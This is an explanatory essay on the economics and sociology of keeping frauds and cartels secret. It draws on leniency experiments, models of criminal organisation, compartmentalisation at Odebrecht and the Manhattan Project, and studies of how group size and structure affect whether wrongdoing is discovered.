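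Naritomi compared retailers, who sell mostly to the public, with wholesalers, who sell mostly to other firms. The programme raised retailers' reported revenue by at least 21% over four years, and probably by more, because wholesalers may have become more honest too. The effect was larger in sectors with many small sales and many different customers. After the state paid the rewards, its tax revenue was still up by 9.3%.

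The model predicts the larger effect among firms with many customers, although a busy snack bar differs from a furniture shop in other ways. The state had also given people a reason to ask for receipts, which would have raised reported sales even without complaints. Naritomi has more direct evidence on whistleblowing. After a first complaint, firms reported 7% more receipts and 3% more revenue.

For at least six months, customers who had won as little as $5 in the lottery asked for more receipts than customers who had the same odds but won nothing. A similar scheme for employees would have to offer far more, because an employee who reports her company may lose her salary, while a customer who complains about a shop can go to another one.

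### Cartels of two and of seven

In the tax model, the bill an employee would face if exposed is a reason to stay silent, but it can become a reason to confess if confessing reduces it. Competition authorities use this against cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess gets a smaller fine or none, and later ones may get a smaller reduction.

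Hamaguchi, Kawagoe and Shibata (2009), in *Group size effects on cartel formation and the enforcement power of leniency*, tested leniency programmes on laboratory cartels with either two or seven members. Every group had to start as a cartel. Members each earned 40 points a round while the cartel lasted and 20 after it ended. In each round, they decided separately whether to report it. If nobody did, the authority had a 10% chance of finding the cartel and fining each member 40 points. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

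*リニエンシー制度の効果* ("The Effects of Leniency Programmes"), a survey in Japanese (Hamaguchi, 2016), gives the share of cartels that no member had reported by the end of a game. Where the table shows a range, the programme had two versions, one with leniency for only the first reporter and one with leniency for all reporters.

| What a member gained by reporting | Cartels of two that survived | Cartels of seven that survived |
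|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| A fine of 5 points instead of 40 | 79–86% | 12–17% |
| No fine | 87–90% | 13–15% |
| A reward from the other members' fines | 46–48% | 5–6% |

Without leniency, seven people kept the secret as well as two. Once members could gain by confessing, group size mattered enormously.

If people decided independently and were as likely to report in a group of seven as in a pair, the 87% survival rate among pairs would imply a 61% rate among groups of seven. Only 13% of those groups survived, so their members must have been more willing to report. With a reward, the same calculation gives a survival rate of 7% for groups of seven, close to the observed 5%.

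The payoffs suggest why. In *An Experimental Study of Leniency Programs* (2005), Hamaguchi and Kawagoe calculated that a member could expect about 157 points if everyone stayed silent, and about 115 if she reported and paid the reduced fine of 5. Their figures also imply that she would get only 80 if she stayed silent and somebody else reported. Silence is worthwhile only if she is at least 45% sure that nobody else will report. In a pair, she needs that much confidence in just one partner, but in a group of seven she has to believe that each of the six others is about 88% likely to stay silent.

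In the volunteer's dilemma, a colleague's report spares an insider the burden of reporting. In a cartel with leniency, a member who stays silent is fined if another member reports, so each extra member makes silence riskier. The same is true of participants in a fraud who risk prosecution. Insiders who knew about the wrongdoing but took no part have no punishment to avoid by reporting.

The 2005 version included only 14 pairs and 12 groups of seven, each of which played ten games under leniency, so the exact rates are uncertain. The experimenters also put strangers together in cartels, whereas real conspirators choose their partners and can respond to the danger by choosing fewer. In *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, Bos and Harrington (2014) show in a theoretical model that a competition authority shrinks the largest stable cartels, because some small firms that would otherwise have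 joined stay out.

The power to expose one another can hold a group together. Hamaguchi's survey describes an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which one version did not reduce the fine for members who reported the cartel. When a partner broke the agreement by charging a lower price, 29% of members reported the cartel even though they had to pay the full fine. Average prices in this version were higher than in a version without any fines, probably because members kept to the agreement for fear of being reported in revenge. A finance director and an accountant who each have proof against the other may be careful not to quarrel for the same reason.

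### Keeping many people quiet at once

Most insiders at a company are not partners in a cartel, and management cannot offer each of them a secret share of the gains. Doing so would be expensive and would alert employees who had noticed nothing. Companies have other methods that work on the whole staff and that management doesn't have to explain.

Stock options, which let an employee buy company shares later at a fixed price, are one such method. Suppose she can buy 1,000 shares at $50 each and the price is now $60, so she could make $10,000. If a fraud comes out and the price drops by 20%, the average fall that Dyck and colleagues observed, each share is worth $48 and she makes nothing from the options. They give her a reason to stay silent even if the company never mentions the fraud to her.

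In 2016 Call, Kedia and Rajgopal found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts. Misreporting companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblowers' allegations. This does not prove that managers meant to buy silence, since a company with an inflated share price may grant more options simply because its staff want them.

Loyalty to the chief executive may also keep senior insiders silent. In 2015 Khanna, Kim and Lu found that fraud was more likely, and detection less likely, where the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Connections through shared schooling, earlier jobs and club memberships had no significant effect. Executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive may lose them if he is forced out, so ten of them may be little more likely to expose a fraud than one. However,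 a chief executive who plans a fraud may also appoint loyal people first, in which case the appointments are partly a result of the planned fraud.

Confidentiality agreements cost almost nothing per employee, because a single form covers everyone. In 2015 the SEC brought its first case over such an agreement, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be fired for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. It paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced. Under American law, companies can't enforce an agreement that prevents employees from going to the SEC, but employees who don't know this may keep quiet anyway.

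A company can also frighten many insiders into silence by dismissing one whistleblower. Kleven and colleagues point out that organised crime can enforce silence with severe punishment, while an ordinary firm can do little worse than dismiss people. But once employees are dismissed, they lose their main reason to stay silent. Japan makes use of this by letting laid-off workers claim unemployment benefit even if their employer never paid its contributions, so that their claims reveal the evasion.

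### How many independent chances 100 insiders give

Stock options, loyalty and fear affect many insiders at the same time, so their decisions to stay silent are correlated. The formula that assumes insiders leak independently therefore overstates the risk of exposure.

The table shows how much this can matter if the average leak rate is 1% a year and leak rates vary between companies according to a beta distribution, a standard way to model a varying probability. The correlation increases from left to right across the columns. In the third column, for example, an insider has a 2% chance of speaking in a year in which a given colleague speaks, instead of the usual 1%.

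| Informed insiders | Chance of a leak in a year if all act independently | If a colleague's chance rises to 2% | If it rises to 6% | If it rises to 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 30% | 21% |
| 500 | 99% | 83% | 47% | 31% |

In the 6% column, 10 insiders create about the same risk of a leak as 8 independent ones, 100 create the same risk as 35, and 500 create the same risk as 63. Going from 100 to 500 insiders therefore adds the equivalent of fewer than 30 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation inside real companies, so we don't know which column applies to any given fraud.

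Insiders who share a reason for silence tend to speak together, for example when a collapse in the share price makes everyone's options worthless. Their shared reason therefore reduces the chance of detection less when a regulator or newspaper waits for a second witness. With 100 insiders, the correlation in the 6% column cuts the chance that at least one speaks within a year from 63% to 30%, but cuts the chance that at least two speak only from 26% to 18%.

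## Dividing the work so that few people see the whole

A company can divide the work of a fraud so that most employees see only their own part and don't understand what they are helping to do. It can then use hundreds of people for a fraud that only a few of them could expose, and it doesn't have to buy the silence of the rest.

Suppose a fraud needs the work of 200 people, and everyone who understands it has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. If all 200 understand it and their decisions to reveal it are independent, the chance of a leak within the year is 87%. If only ten understand it, the chance is 10%. The other 190 still do their part of the work, but they have nothing to reveal because they don't know it serves a fraud.

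Unwitting contributors may find out, however. The table starts with ten informed insiders and 190 unwitting contributors. It assumes that some of the 190 work out the truth each year, at a steady pace, and are then as likely to talk as anyone else who knows.

| Chance per year that an unwitting contributor works it out | Informed insiders after five years | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
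| 0% | 10 | 39% |
| 1% | 19 | 52% |
| 2% | 28 | 62% |
| 5% | 53 | 80% |
| 10% | 88 | 93% |

Dividing the work protects a short fraud better than a long one. Even at 5%, the chance of a leak in the first year is only 14%, but after five years more than 50 people know about the fraud.

How much dividing the work helps the company also depends on how much insiders rely on each other to report. In Campos-Mercade's model, with the cost of reporting at half the benefit, cutting the number of informed insiders from 200 to ten reduces the chance of a report from 50% to 10% if 1% of people would report when no one else knew. If 10% would, the chance rises slightly, to 54%, because people in the smaller group rely on each other less. The company can try to choose ten people who would never report, but who needs to know often depends on the job.

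### Four measures of a secret

How easy a secret is to keep depends on more than the number of people who know it. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) analysed government secrets, starting from a distinction by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that something is being hidden from them, and deep if they have no idea. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, the secret is shallow. If she doesn't know that the meeting took place, it is deep.

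Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know the secret exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

He expects larger groups to leak partly because more people might talk. Their members also exchange more messages, which outsiders can use as clues, and people who each know only a part can combine what they know.

Pozen uses an imagined Central Intelligence Agency plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister to show why it matters what kinds of people know a secret. Intelligence officers share a background and a habit of secrecy. If a few Department of Justice lawyers hear of the plan, they may object that it is illegal and take their objections to other officials. A company's internal auditors and compliance lawyers could have the same effect. In an invented example, if ten sales managers each have a 0.1% chance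 of leaking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 1%. Adding one lawyer with a 5% chance of leaking raises it to about 6%.

People who know that a secret exists may still not suspect a crime. Pozen points out that Americans in the Second World War expected their government to develop new weapons in secret, but hardly any could have expected an atomic bomb. Employees likewise expect a company to keep its prices and product plans confidential, so a restricted file doesn't alarm them. This ordinary secrecy makes it easier to keep each employee to one part of the work, because nobody has to explain why a colleague may not see a document.

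Writing about governments, Pozen considers whether people learn of a plan early enough to influence it. The timing also affects the risk of a leak. If each insider has a 1% chance of leaking per year, ten people who know about a five-year fraud from the start create a 39% chance of a leak, compared with 10% if they learn of it in the final year. Machiavelli advised telling accomplices at the last moment for the same reason, since it gives them less time to leak.

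Pozen argues from examples and does not quantify leaks, so his four measures suggest what to look for but do not show how much each one matters.

### Trust against vulnerability

Because no court will enforce an agreement to commit a crime, participants need to know something about each other, if only to be sure that the others will do their part. The economics working paper *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006; revised version 2008) models how a secret organisation should share information when every disclosure also helps the police.

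In their model, each member repeatedly decides whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs a member *c* and gives every member a benefit λ. Because λ is smaller than *c*, each would rather leave the work to others, although everyone gains if all cooperate. A member can make himself more trustworthy by giving a colleague incriminating evidence about himself, because the colleague can then punish him if he shirks. But if the police catch the colleague, they find the evidence and catch the member too.

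Each member should confide in at most one other person, since a second confidant could not punish him more severely than the first and would only give the police another way to reach him. The police can also follow a chain of confidants, so if Ann confides in Bob and Bob confides in Carla, the police can get from Carla to Ann.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate the choice with an organisation of four members. It gains 1 for each member who has confided in somebody, because that member then cooperates, and loses 2 for each member the police catch. The table compares four arrangements in an extended version of their example, with a 25% chance that the police find any given member directly.

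| Who holds evidence about whom | Chance that the police catch a given member | Gain to the organisation over sharing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody about anybody | 25% | 0 |
| Two separate pairs, each member about the other | 44% | 2.5 |
| One member about the other three | 25% for him, 44% for the others | 1.9 |
| Everybody about everybody | 68% | 0.5 |

Separate pairs are best here because each member has a reason to cooperate and one arrest can expose only one other person. This arrangement resembles the small cells of resistance movements and terrorist groups.

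The best structure changes if some members are much more likely to be caught than others. Once the risk for two of the four exceeds about 44%, those two should confide in the safer pair instead of each other. When the differences in risk are large, the best structure is a hierarchy in which the safest members hold the evidence about those most likely to be caught.

A hierarchy can also be best when the police find people by watching for crimes such as drug sales. The person at the centre then takes no part in the crimes, so the police have no reason to notice him. Baccara and Bar-Isaac compare this with accounts of the Sicilian Mafia, whose leaders reportedly knew a great deal about the organisation but kept away from its daily business.

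One surprising result is that if the police investigate everyone equally and the members respond by forming pairs, the police can do better by leaving one member alone. The others then have a reason to entrust their secrets to him, and the resulting hierarchy is less productive than the pairs.

The paper also applies the model to cartels, but a company that commits fraud has an advantage over a gang because its unwitting contributors work for wages, under contracts that courts enforce. The company therefore needs no hold over them and can keep them unaware of the fraud. Only the knowing participants have to exchange incriminating knowledge. The model also leaves out members who inform voluntarily, although a volunteer with evidence would do the same damage as a prisoner who informs.

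### Who was convicted in the electrical equipment cartels

Price-fixing among American makers of heavy electrical equipment gave researchers a rare chance to compare the structures of real conspiracies. Managers of competing companies met regularly between 1956 and 1959. On 6 February 1961 a judge in Philadelphia sent seven executives to jail, gave 23 others suspended jail sentences and fined the companies nearly $2 million, according to Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy*. Geis's *White Collar Crime* records that several of the defendants were vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the two largest companies in the industry.

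In 1993 the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner published a study of who had dealt with whom in the cartels for switchgear, transformers and turbines. The whole case involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines. According to a summary of the study, Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, Baker and Faulkner started from the theory that legal organisations handle routine work best with central control and complicated work best without it.

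The turbine cartel was the most centralised of the three, even though fixing turbine prices required difficult, ambiguous decisions. The switchgear and transformer cartels, which had regular orders and easier tasks, had two tiers with a buffer between the senior and junior levels, and largely ran themselves. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for secrecy, as well as efficiency, had shaped these networks.

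Four things made a guilty verdict more likely, listed here from the strongest to the weakest:

- being in the thick of the conspiracy
- belonging to a decentralised conspiracy
- being a top executive in the centralised turbine conspiracy
- holding a position in the middle of the organisation

The strongest factor is the number of fellow conspirators a person deals with, because each is a potential witness against him. The result for top executives also fits Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model. A central figure is safe only if he can stay out of the illegal work. The turbine decisions apparently needed senior people, who lost that protection by taking part. In the simpler cartels, the buffer could shield senior people.

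Investigators uncovered all three conspiracies, so the study shows who suffered most afterwards but can't show which structure was best at avoiding detection. Three cartels in one industry are also too few to separate the effect of structure from other differences between them.

Some complicated networks are decentralised. In *How a cartel operates*, Ponce and Roldán (2017) used European Commission data to reconstruct contacts in a graphite electrode cartel. They found that it was decentralised, with few of the possible links between participants, and that rank strongly influenced who organised the meetings. They suggest that the cartel may have limited contacts for security, though it may also have had no need for more.

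### Odebrecht's department of bribery

The Brazilian construction group Odebrecht had a separate business unit for bribery. In December 2016 the group and its petrochemical affiliate Braskem pleaded guilty in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Odebrecht and Braskem Plead Guilty* describes a secret financial structure that the group built to pay foreign officials and political parties. By 2006 this structure had grown into the Division of Structured Operations, whose head reported to the highest levels of the group until about 2009. The division was part of a subsidiary that built roads, power plants and other projects in Brazil.

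Members of the division exchanged secure emails and instant messages through their own system, Drousys, using passwords and code names, according to TRACE International, an anti-bribery organisation. Another system, MyWebDay, processed payments and produced spreadsheets that tracked a "shadow" budget. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the division received money that did not appear in the company's ordinary books and sometimes sent it through many offshore companies and bank accounts.

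This arrangement separated the bribes from the work of ordinary employees. An engineer could build a road and an accountant could book its costs without seeing the bribe that won the contract. Code names could also keep a person who processed a payment from learning who received it.

Construction Equipment Guide, citing the American charges, reports that the division paid about $788 million in twelve countries. In return, Odebrecht got public contracts, favourable laws and cheaper materials. Odebrecht agreed that the appropriate criminal fine was $4.5 billion, subject to what it could afford, with 80% going to Brazil.

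However, people outside the division also had to know about the bribes. Top executives directed the scheme. Braskem often sent its own bribes through the division, so somebody at Braskem had to know about the channel. Every bribe also needed a recipient and often a go-between. American prosecutors alleged that, in Panama, two brothers handled about $28 million for high-ranking officials. The recipients and go-betweens did not work for Odebrecht, and it could not stop them from dealing with banks or from confessing if arrested.

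Brazilian investigators reached Odebrecht through Operation Car Wash, a money-laundering inquiry that led them to bribes at the state oil company Petrobras. Authorities in Brazil, the United States and Switzerland then worked together on the case, according to Federal Times' *DOJ helps shut down international department of bribery* (2016). Because the investigation began outside the division, the division's passwords could not prevent it.

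A unit that secretly pays out hundreds of millions of dollars has to keep records, or its own members could steal the money without anyone noticing. Odebrecht collected those records in one place, which kept them from most employees but also gathered much of the evidence against the company.

### How often the Manhattan Project leaked

The American programme to build the atomic bomb was much larger than any corporate fraud and, unusually, its security staff counted the leaks. The project's official history, which the government declassified in 2014, records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people. Secrecy News (2014), a newsletter on government secrecy, also quotes figures of about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental.

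The investigations of "loose talk" or leakage took place from September 1943 onwards, according to another passage of the history quoted in Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Were Leaked*. The same passage records that the staff took corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material.

If an average of 100,000 people worked on the project and the 1,500 cases arose over two years, the leak rate was roughly 0.75 cases per 100 people per year. That is near the upper end of the 0.1% to 1% range estimated earlier for companies. However, the two figures measure different things, because the company estimate counts only disclosures that lead to discovery, whereas most of these 1,500 cases revealed little. The project's figure also omits any leak that the security staff never heard about.

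Despite these leaks, the project kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan. Compartmentalization probably helped, because a careless remark by someone who did not know the purpose of the work could give away little more than its location or materials. According to the Nuclear Museum, top scientists and engineers generally knew the goal, and those at Los Alamos wore white badges that admitted them to Robert Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress. Less senior workers wore red or blue badges.

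Secrecy failed where people knew the most. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a Department of Energy history, acknowledges that Soviet spies penetrated Los Alamos and several other sites and sent home information that sped up the Soviet bomb. A few well-placed informants did more damage than the many accidental leaks. Oppenheimer's lectures covered some of the main problems the scientists were trying to solve, which suggests why the project could not simply tell them less. Solving those problems required people who understood each other's work.

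A company could not copy most of the Manhattan Project's precautions. The project censored the mail at Los Alamos, and its workers knew they were keeping a legitimate wartime secret. Employees who discover a fraud have no such reason to keep it secret.

### Where the division breaks down

Someone has to make the parts of a fraud fit together, however the company divides the work. False sales need matching invoices, delivery notes and bank entries, and the person who matches them has to know which sales are false. Even if only a few people know at any one time, the number who have ever known grows as successors replace those who leave. If there are only two or three insiders, few people can keep the fraud going when one falls ill.

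Unwitting contributors create work for the core participants because they are trying to do their jobs properly and, unlike informed accomplices, don't know which questions to avoid. A quality engineer who doesn't know that a test result is false may investigate why it differs from the previous one. If each of 190 such people has a 5% chance of asking an awkward question in a year, the participants have to answer an average of nine or ten a year, and every answer has to agree with the earlier ones.

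Secrecy also makes plans worse. Pozen notes the argument that secrecy keeps out criticism, so even well-meaning officials overlook important facts and reinforce their biases. Participants in a fraud have the same difficulty, because they can't ask a tax specialist or an engineer whether their plan will work without revealing it.

Employees can also combine the fragments they know. Imagine that one group of employees knows that a supplier has no warehouse and another knows how much the company pays it. Nobody in either group is an informed insider, but a conversation between one person from each group could make both of them informed insiders. If there are ten people in each group, 100 pairs could have that conversation. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of having it in a given year, the chance that at least one pair does is about 10%. Doubling each group to 20 people makes 400 pairs and more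 than triples the chance, to 33%.

Dividing the fraud into more parts makes accidental discovery less likely, because more people would have to share what they know. It is less effective against an internal auditor or a new finance director who has access to every department's records and can put the parts together alone.

Finally, outsiders may notice the results. The Nuclear Museum's *Media Censorship* reports that although the Manhattan Project employed censors, a newspaper published the name and location of one of its secret cities and named Oppenheimer as the city's director. A company has less control over what people can see. Anyone with the right equipment can test a product once it is sold, as researchers did when they measured Volkswagen's diesel emissions on the road. Having fewer informed insiders does not reduce this risk, and people other than employees brought to light most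 of the known frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample.

### Silos that nobody designed

Dividing work can also prevent anyone from seeing the whole even when no one intends to hide anything. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Vaughan (1996) studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure keeps information from people who need it. Specialists work in separate groups, and reports lose detail as they move up the hierarchy.

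Structural secrecy was only part of Vaughan's explanation. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals (O-rings) in the booster rockets more than the designers expected. As the shuttle kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, which Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, pressure to keep to the schedule and budget made such compromises routine. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes how Vaughan found a similar pattern before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

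Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. NASA's managers had the relevant information beforehand, and people had warned them against launching. So someone can have the facts and still not be an informed insider, because she does not recognise what they mean. In a company, staff who have seen the same irregular entry every quarter for years may no longer see anything wrong with it. Far more people can then have access to the evidence than would think of reporting it.

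Silos and deliberate compartmentalization can look the same to most employees, but they differ in who knows the whole. At Odebrecht, the division's leaders knew what the payments were for, and somebody had set up the code names, the separate messaging system and the second budget to hide them. An investigator who finds such devices has good evidence of intent. In ordinary silos, there may be no informed insider who could leak.

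Rewards and leniency can't help in that situation, because they only influence people who know they have something to report. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan similarly criticises relying on punishment to control organisations, because it assumes that people weigh the consequences of breaking the rules and neglects how their surroundings shape what they see as normal. Where the facts are scattered across departments, a review that combines their records is more likely than a hotline to find the problem.

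Silos that were not designed to conceal anything can also become a means of deliberate concealment. A manager may discover that a dangerous defect has gone unnoticed because of the silos, and decide to leave them as they are. His staff know no more than before, but the company now has one insider who knows about the defect and benefits from their ignorance.

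## What real frauds show about group size and time to discovery

In ACFE's 2026 survey of frauds against employers, frauds with more participants were not discovered sooner, contrary to what the simplest leak model predicts.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to discovery | Typical loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
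| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

If only the perpetrators could leak a fraud, each at the same constant rate, a fraud with two perpetrators should last half as long as a fraud with one, and a fraud with three should last a third as long. This prediction also assumes that every fraud is eventually discovered and that leaks are the only way to discover one. The next table drops these assumptions one at a time. It starts from the observed 12 months for a single perpetrator and gives the model's predictions for two and three.

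| Assumptions | One perpetrator | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only perpetrators know, and every fraud comes out through a leak | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Two thirds of one-person frauds end unnoticed | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| Leaks also account for only 24% of one-person discoveries | 12 months | 11 months | 10 months |
| Nine other people also know about each fraud | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

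The second row shows the effect of leaving out frauds that end without being discovered. In this row, a second perpetrator raises the share of frauds that are discovered from a third to a half, but the survey does not measure that share. The third row uses the proportion of cases that employees' tips uncovered.

The last row is the most relevant to the number of insiders because it also counts people who knew about the fraud but took no part. With nine such people, going from one perpetrator to three raises the number who know only from 10 to 12. The predicted time to discovery then falls by about a week, a difference that disappears when the figures are rounded to whole months. Under plausible assumptions, the leak model therefore predicts equal medians, but we would also see equal medians if group size had no effect.

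Some perpetrators are not insiders at all. Of the accomplices that investigators listed, 48% were other employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers.

### More hands, fewer obstacles

A larger group can also make a fraud harder to find. Companies often require one employee to order goods, another to approve the invoice and a third to pay it, so that a lone thief has to deceive two colleagues. If all three collude, the control fails. ACFE suggests that this helps explain the larger losses. Collusion could also offset any increase in leaks, but the survey does not measure either effect separately.

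ACFE asked each investigator for their largest recent case, which may also hide a difference in how long frauds by one person and by larger groups last. At the typical rates in the table, three or more perpetrators steal $100,000 in less than four months, while one perpetrator takes about 22 months. A one-person fraud caught quickly was therefore less likely to be an investigator's largest case. If the survey had included more of these, the median for one perpetrator would probably have been shorter than 12 months, and frauds by larger groups would have appeared to last longer by comparison.

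The perpetrator's rank makes a much clearer difference to how long a fraud lasts than the number of perpetrators does. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 14 months for managers and 23 months for owners or executives. Frauds by executives may last longer because executives can override controls or punish an accountant who asks questions.

The median time to discovery was 11 months at organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel, and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with hotlines may also have better auditors, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference. Still, the gap suggests that fraud is discovered sooner when the people who know about it have somewhere to report it.

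### Do larger cartels end sooner?

Cartels, a kind of wrongdoing that benefits the companies involved, provide a second test. Competition authorities often publish a cartel's members and its start and end dates, so researchers can compare its size with its duration.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had found guilty since 1990. The cartels had between 2 and 35 member companies, with an average of 7.4. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years.

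Levenstein and Suslow estimated how each feature of a cartel affected its chance of ending in a given year. They separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that ended because members quarrelled, cheated, faced new competitors or chose to confess. The number of members had no statistically significant effect on either kind of ending. They report that every earlier study of this type also found that the number of members had no effect on break-up.

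Later studies disagree about whether larger cartels last longer. Burnier da Silveira (2025), in *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil*, summarises two studies from 2016 in which larger cartels were shorter-lived. Bertrand and Lumineau studied 41 cartels that the European Commission had punished, and Feinberg, Kim and Park studied cases from South Korea. But Burnier da Silveira found that larger cartels lasted longer in his own sample of all 120 cartels that the Brazilian authority punished between 1999 and 2022.

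| Study | Cartels | Typical duration | Cartels with more members or defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenstein and Suslow | 81 international | 8.1 years (mean) | No significant difference |
| Bertrand and Lumineau | 41 in the European Union | 7.95 years (mean) | Ended sooner |
| Feinberg, Kim and Park | Several hundred in South Korea | 14 months (median) | Generally ended sooner |
| Burnier da Silveira | 120 in Brazil | 4.1 years (mean), 1 year (median) | Lasted longer |

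The Brazilian result is weak evidence that large groups keep secrets better. Burnier da Silveira counted defendants, and the authority may have acquitted some of them. One of his regressions also gave the opposite result, with more defendants in shorter cartels.

A cartel may also have many defendants because it lasted a long time. If a sales manager who attends the meetings retires after five years and her successor takes her place, the authority can charge both, even though only one person from that company took part at a time. This would explain why duration correlated more strongly with the number of individuals (0.40) than with the number of companies (0.20), since a company is less likely than a manager to be replaced.

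Researchers also have trouble separating a cartel's size from its organisation. Connor (2011) found that cartels with support from a third party averaged 15.5 members, compared with 4.7 for those with no known third party. Trade associations can play this role by collecting sales figures or settling disputes. According to Levenstein and Suslow, cartels that relied on a trade association were less likely to fall apart on their own but more likely to be caught. The association kept the members together but probably also attracted attention and created records.

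If large cartels survive only with this kind of help, comparing surviving cartels will understate how fragile a large group is without it. Abrantes-Metz, Connor and Metz also warn in *The Determinants of Cartel Duration* that estimates of duration are sensitive to differences between cartels that researchers cannot observe.

Very short cartels are missing from most of these samples. Fewer than 10% of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample lasted two years or less, and they note that the authorities may never notice one that collapses quickly. If twenty companies agree on a price and one undercuts it the next month, that cartel is unlikely to appear in the data. The leak model predicts that many large groups will fail early, but these studies provide little evidence on whether they do.

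Finally, all these studies count companies or defendants, not the people who knew. A cartel of two multinationals may have more informed insiders than a cartel of ten small builders. The studies' results conflict, so the number of member companies is unlikely to have a large effect everywhere, but the effect of the number of insiders could be quite different.

### Which cartels produce a confession

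Under the European Union's leniency policy, the first company to supply enough evidence for the Commission to inspect suspected cartel members' premises gets full immunity from fines. The Commission introduced the policy in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002. Since 1993, the United States has offered automatic amnesty to the first company to confess, provided an investigation has not already begun.

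In the laboratory, such offers broke up cartels of seven far more often than cartels of two. Levenstein and Suslow did not find this pattern in 81 real cartels. They counted voluntary confession among the ways a cartel ends by itself, and the number of members did not significantly affect the likelihood of such endings. They could easily have missed a moderate effect with so few cartels, and real conspirators, unlike those in the laboratory, choose their partners.

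The cartels that ended with a voluntary confession had lasted 10.3 years on average, compared with 8.2 years for those that the authorities found without a confession, a related case or a customer's complaint. In Brazil, cartels lasted an average of 7.7 years in cases with a leniency application and 2.8 years in cases without one.

These figures do not mean that leniency makes cartels last longer. A cartel that began in the 1980s had to survive for years before any member could use the new rules. Levenstein and Suslow also found support for a theory that tougher enforcement destroys the weakest cartels first, so the ones caught afterwards are older. Burnier da Silveira suggests that a company that confesses brings better records, which let the authority prove an earlier starting date.

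In individual cases, a cartel's profitability seems to matter more than its size. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc was under indictment in the United States for fixing vitamin prices when it confessed to another cartel, in the animal feed additive methionine. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. The European Commission later fined Rhône-Poulenc for this cartel and granted leniency to the other member, Merck.

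Shell applied for leniency in the candle wax cartel in March 2005, a month after the members met in a Hamburg hotel and failed to agree on prices. A company may know about a cartel for many years and confess only when its share of the profits is no longer worth protecting, so a model that assumes a constant leak rate would not predict when it confesses.

Levenstein and Suslow's other results fit this explanation. Cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate a member for lost sales were less likely to break up, while those that punished members for cheating were more likely to. A cartel was also more likely to break up if a member earned too little to pay the interest on its debts. Whether a cartel lasts may depend more on its most dissatisfied or desperate member than on how many members it has.

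A single employee can also reveal a cartel that the company wants to keep secret. Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American food company Archer Daniels Midland, cooperated with the FBI, and in 1995 the authorities broke up an international cartel in lysine, another feed additive. Whistleblowers also triggered the investigations of cartels in citric acid, ferrosilicon and chemical shipping.

### Madoff's small circle

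Studies of large samples rarely record who knew about a fraud, whom they told and what happened next. Court documents and official inquiries give more of this detail for individual cases, including Bernard Madoff's investment fraud in New York.

Madoff told his clients that he was buying and selling shares for them, but he hardly traded for them and used some clients' money to pay others who wanted to withdraw theirs. He told the court in 2009 that the fraud had begun in the early 1990s, but prosecutors later dated it to the 1970s. When he was arrested in December 2008, his clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

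Madoff kept the fund on a separate floor from his legitimate trading business, which employed most of his staff. Courts convicted 15 people, including Madoff, his accountant and five employees who stood trial together in 2014. Some were guilty of false record-keeping or tax offences, and not all admitted knowing about the central fraud, so probably fewer than 15 people understood the whole scheme.

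No employee is known to have reported Madoff's fraud. According to the SEC's 2009 complaint against two computer programmers who helped produce the false records, they told Madoff in 2006 that they would no longer do so. Madoff told his deputy, Frank DiPascali, to pay them whatever they wanted to stay quiet, and they accepted a pay rise of about 25% and a bonus.

The warnings about Madoff came from outsiders. In *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, the SEC's inspector general (2009) found that the agency had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. One came from Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst who sent the agency several versions of his analysis. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

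Madoff's fraud ended during the financial crisis because clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion that he did not have. He confessed to his sons, who reported him to the authorities.

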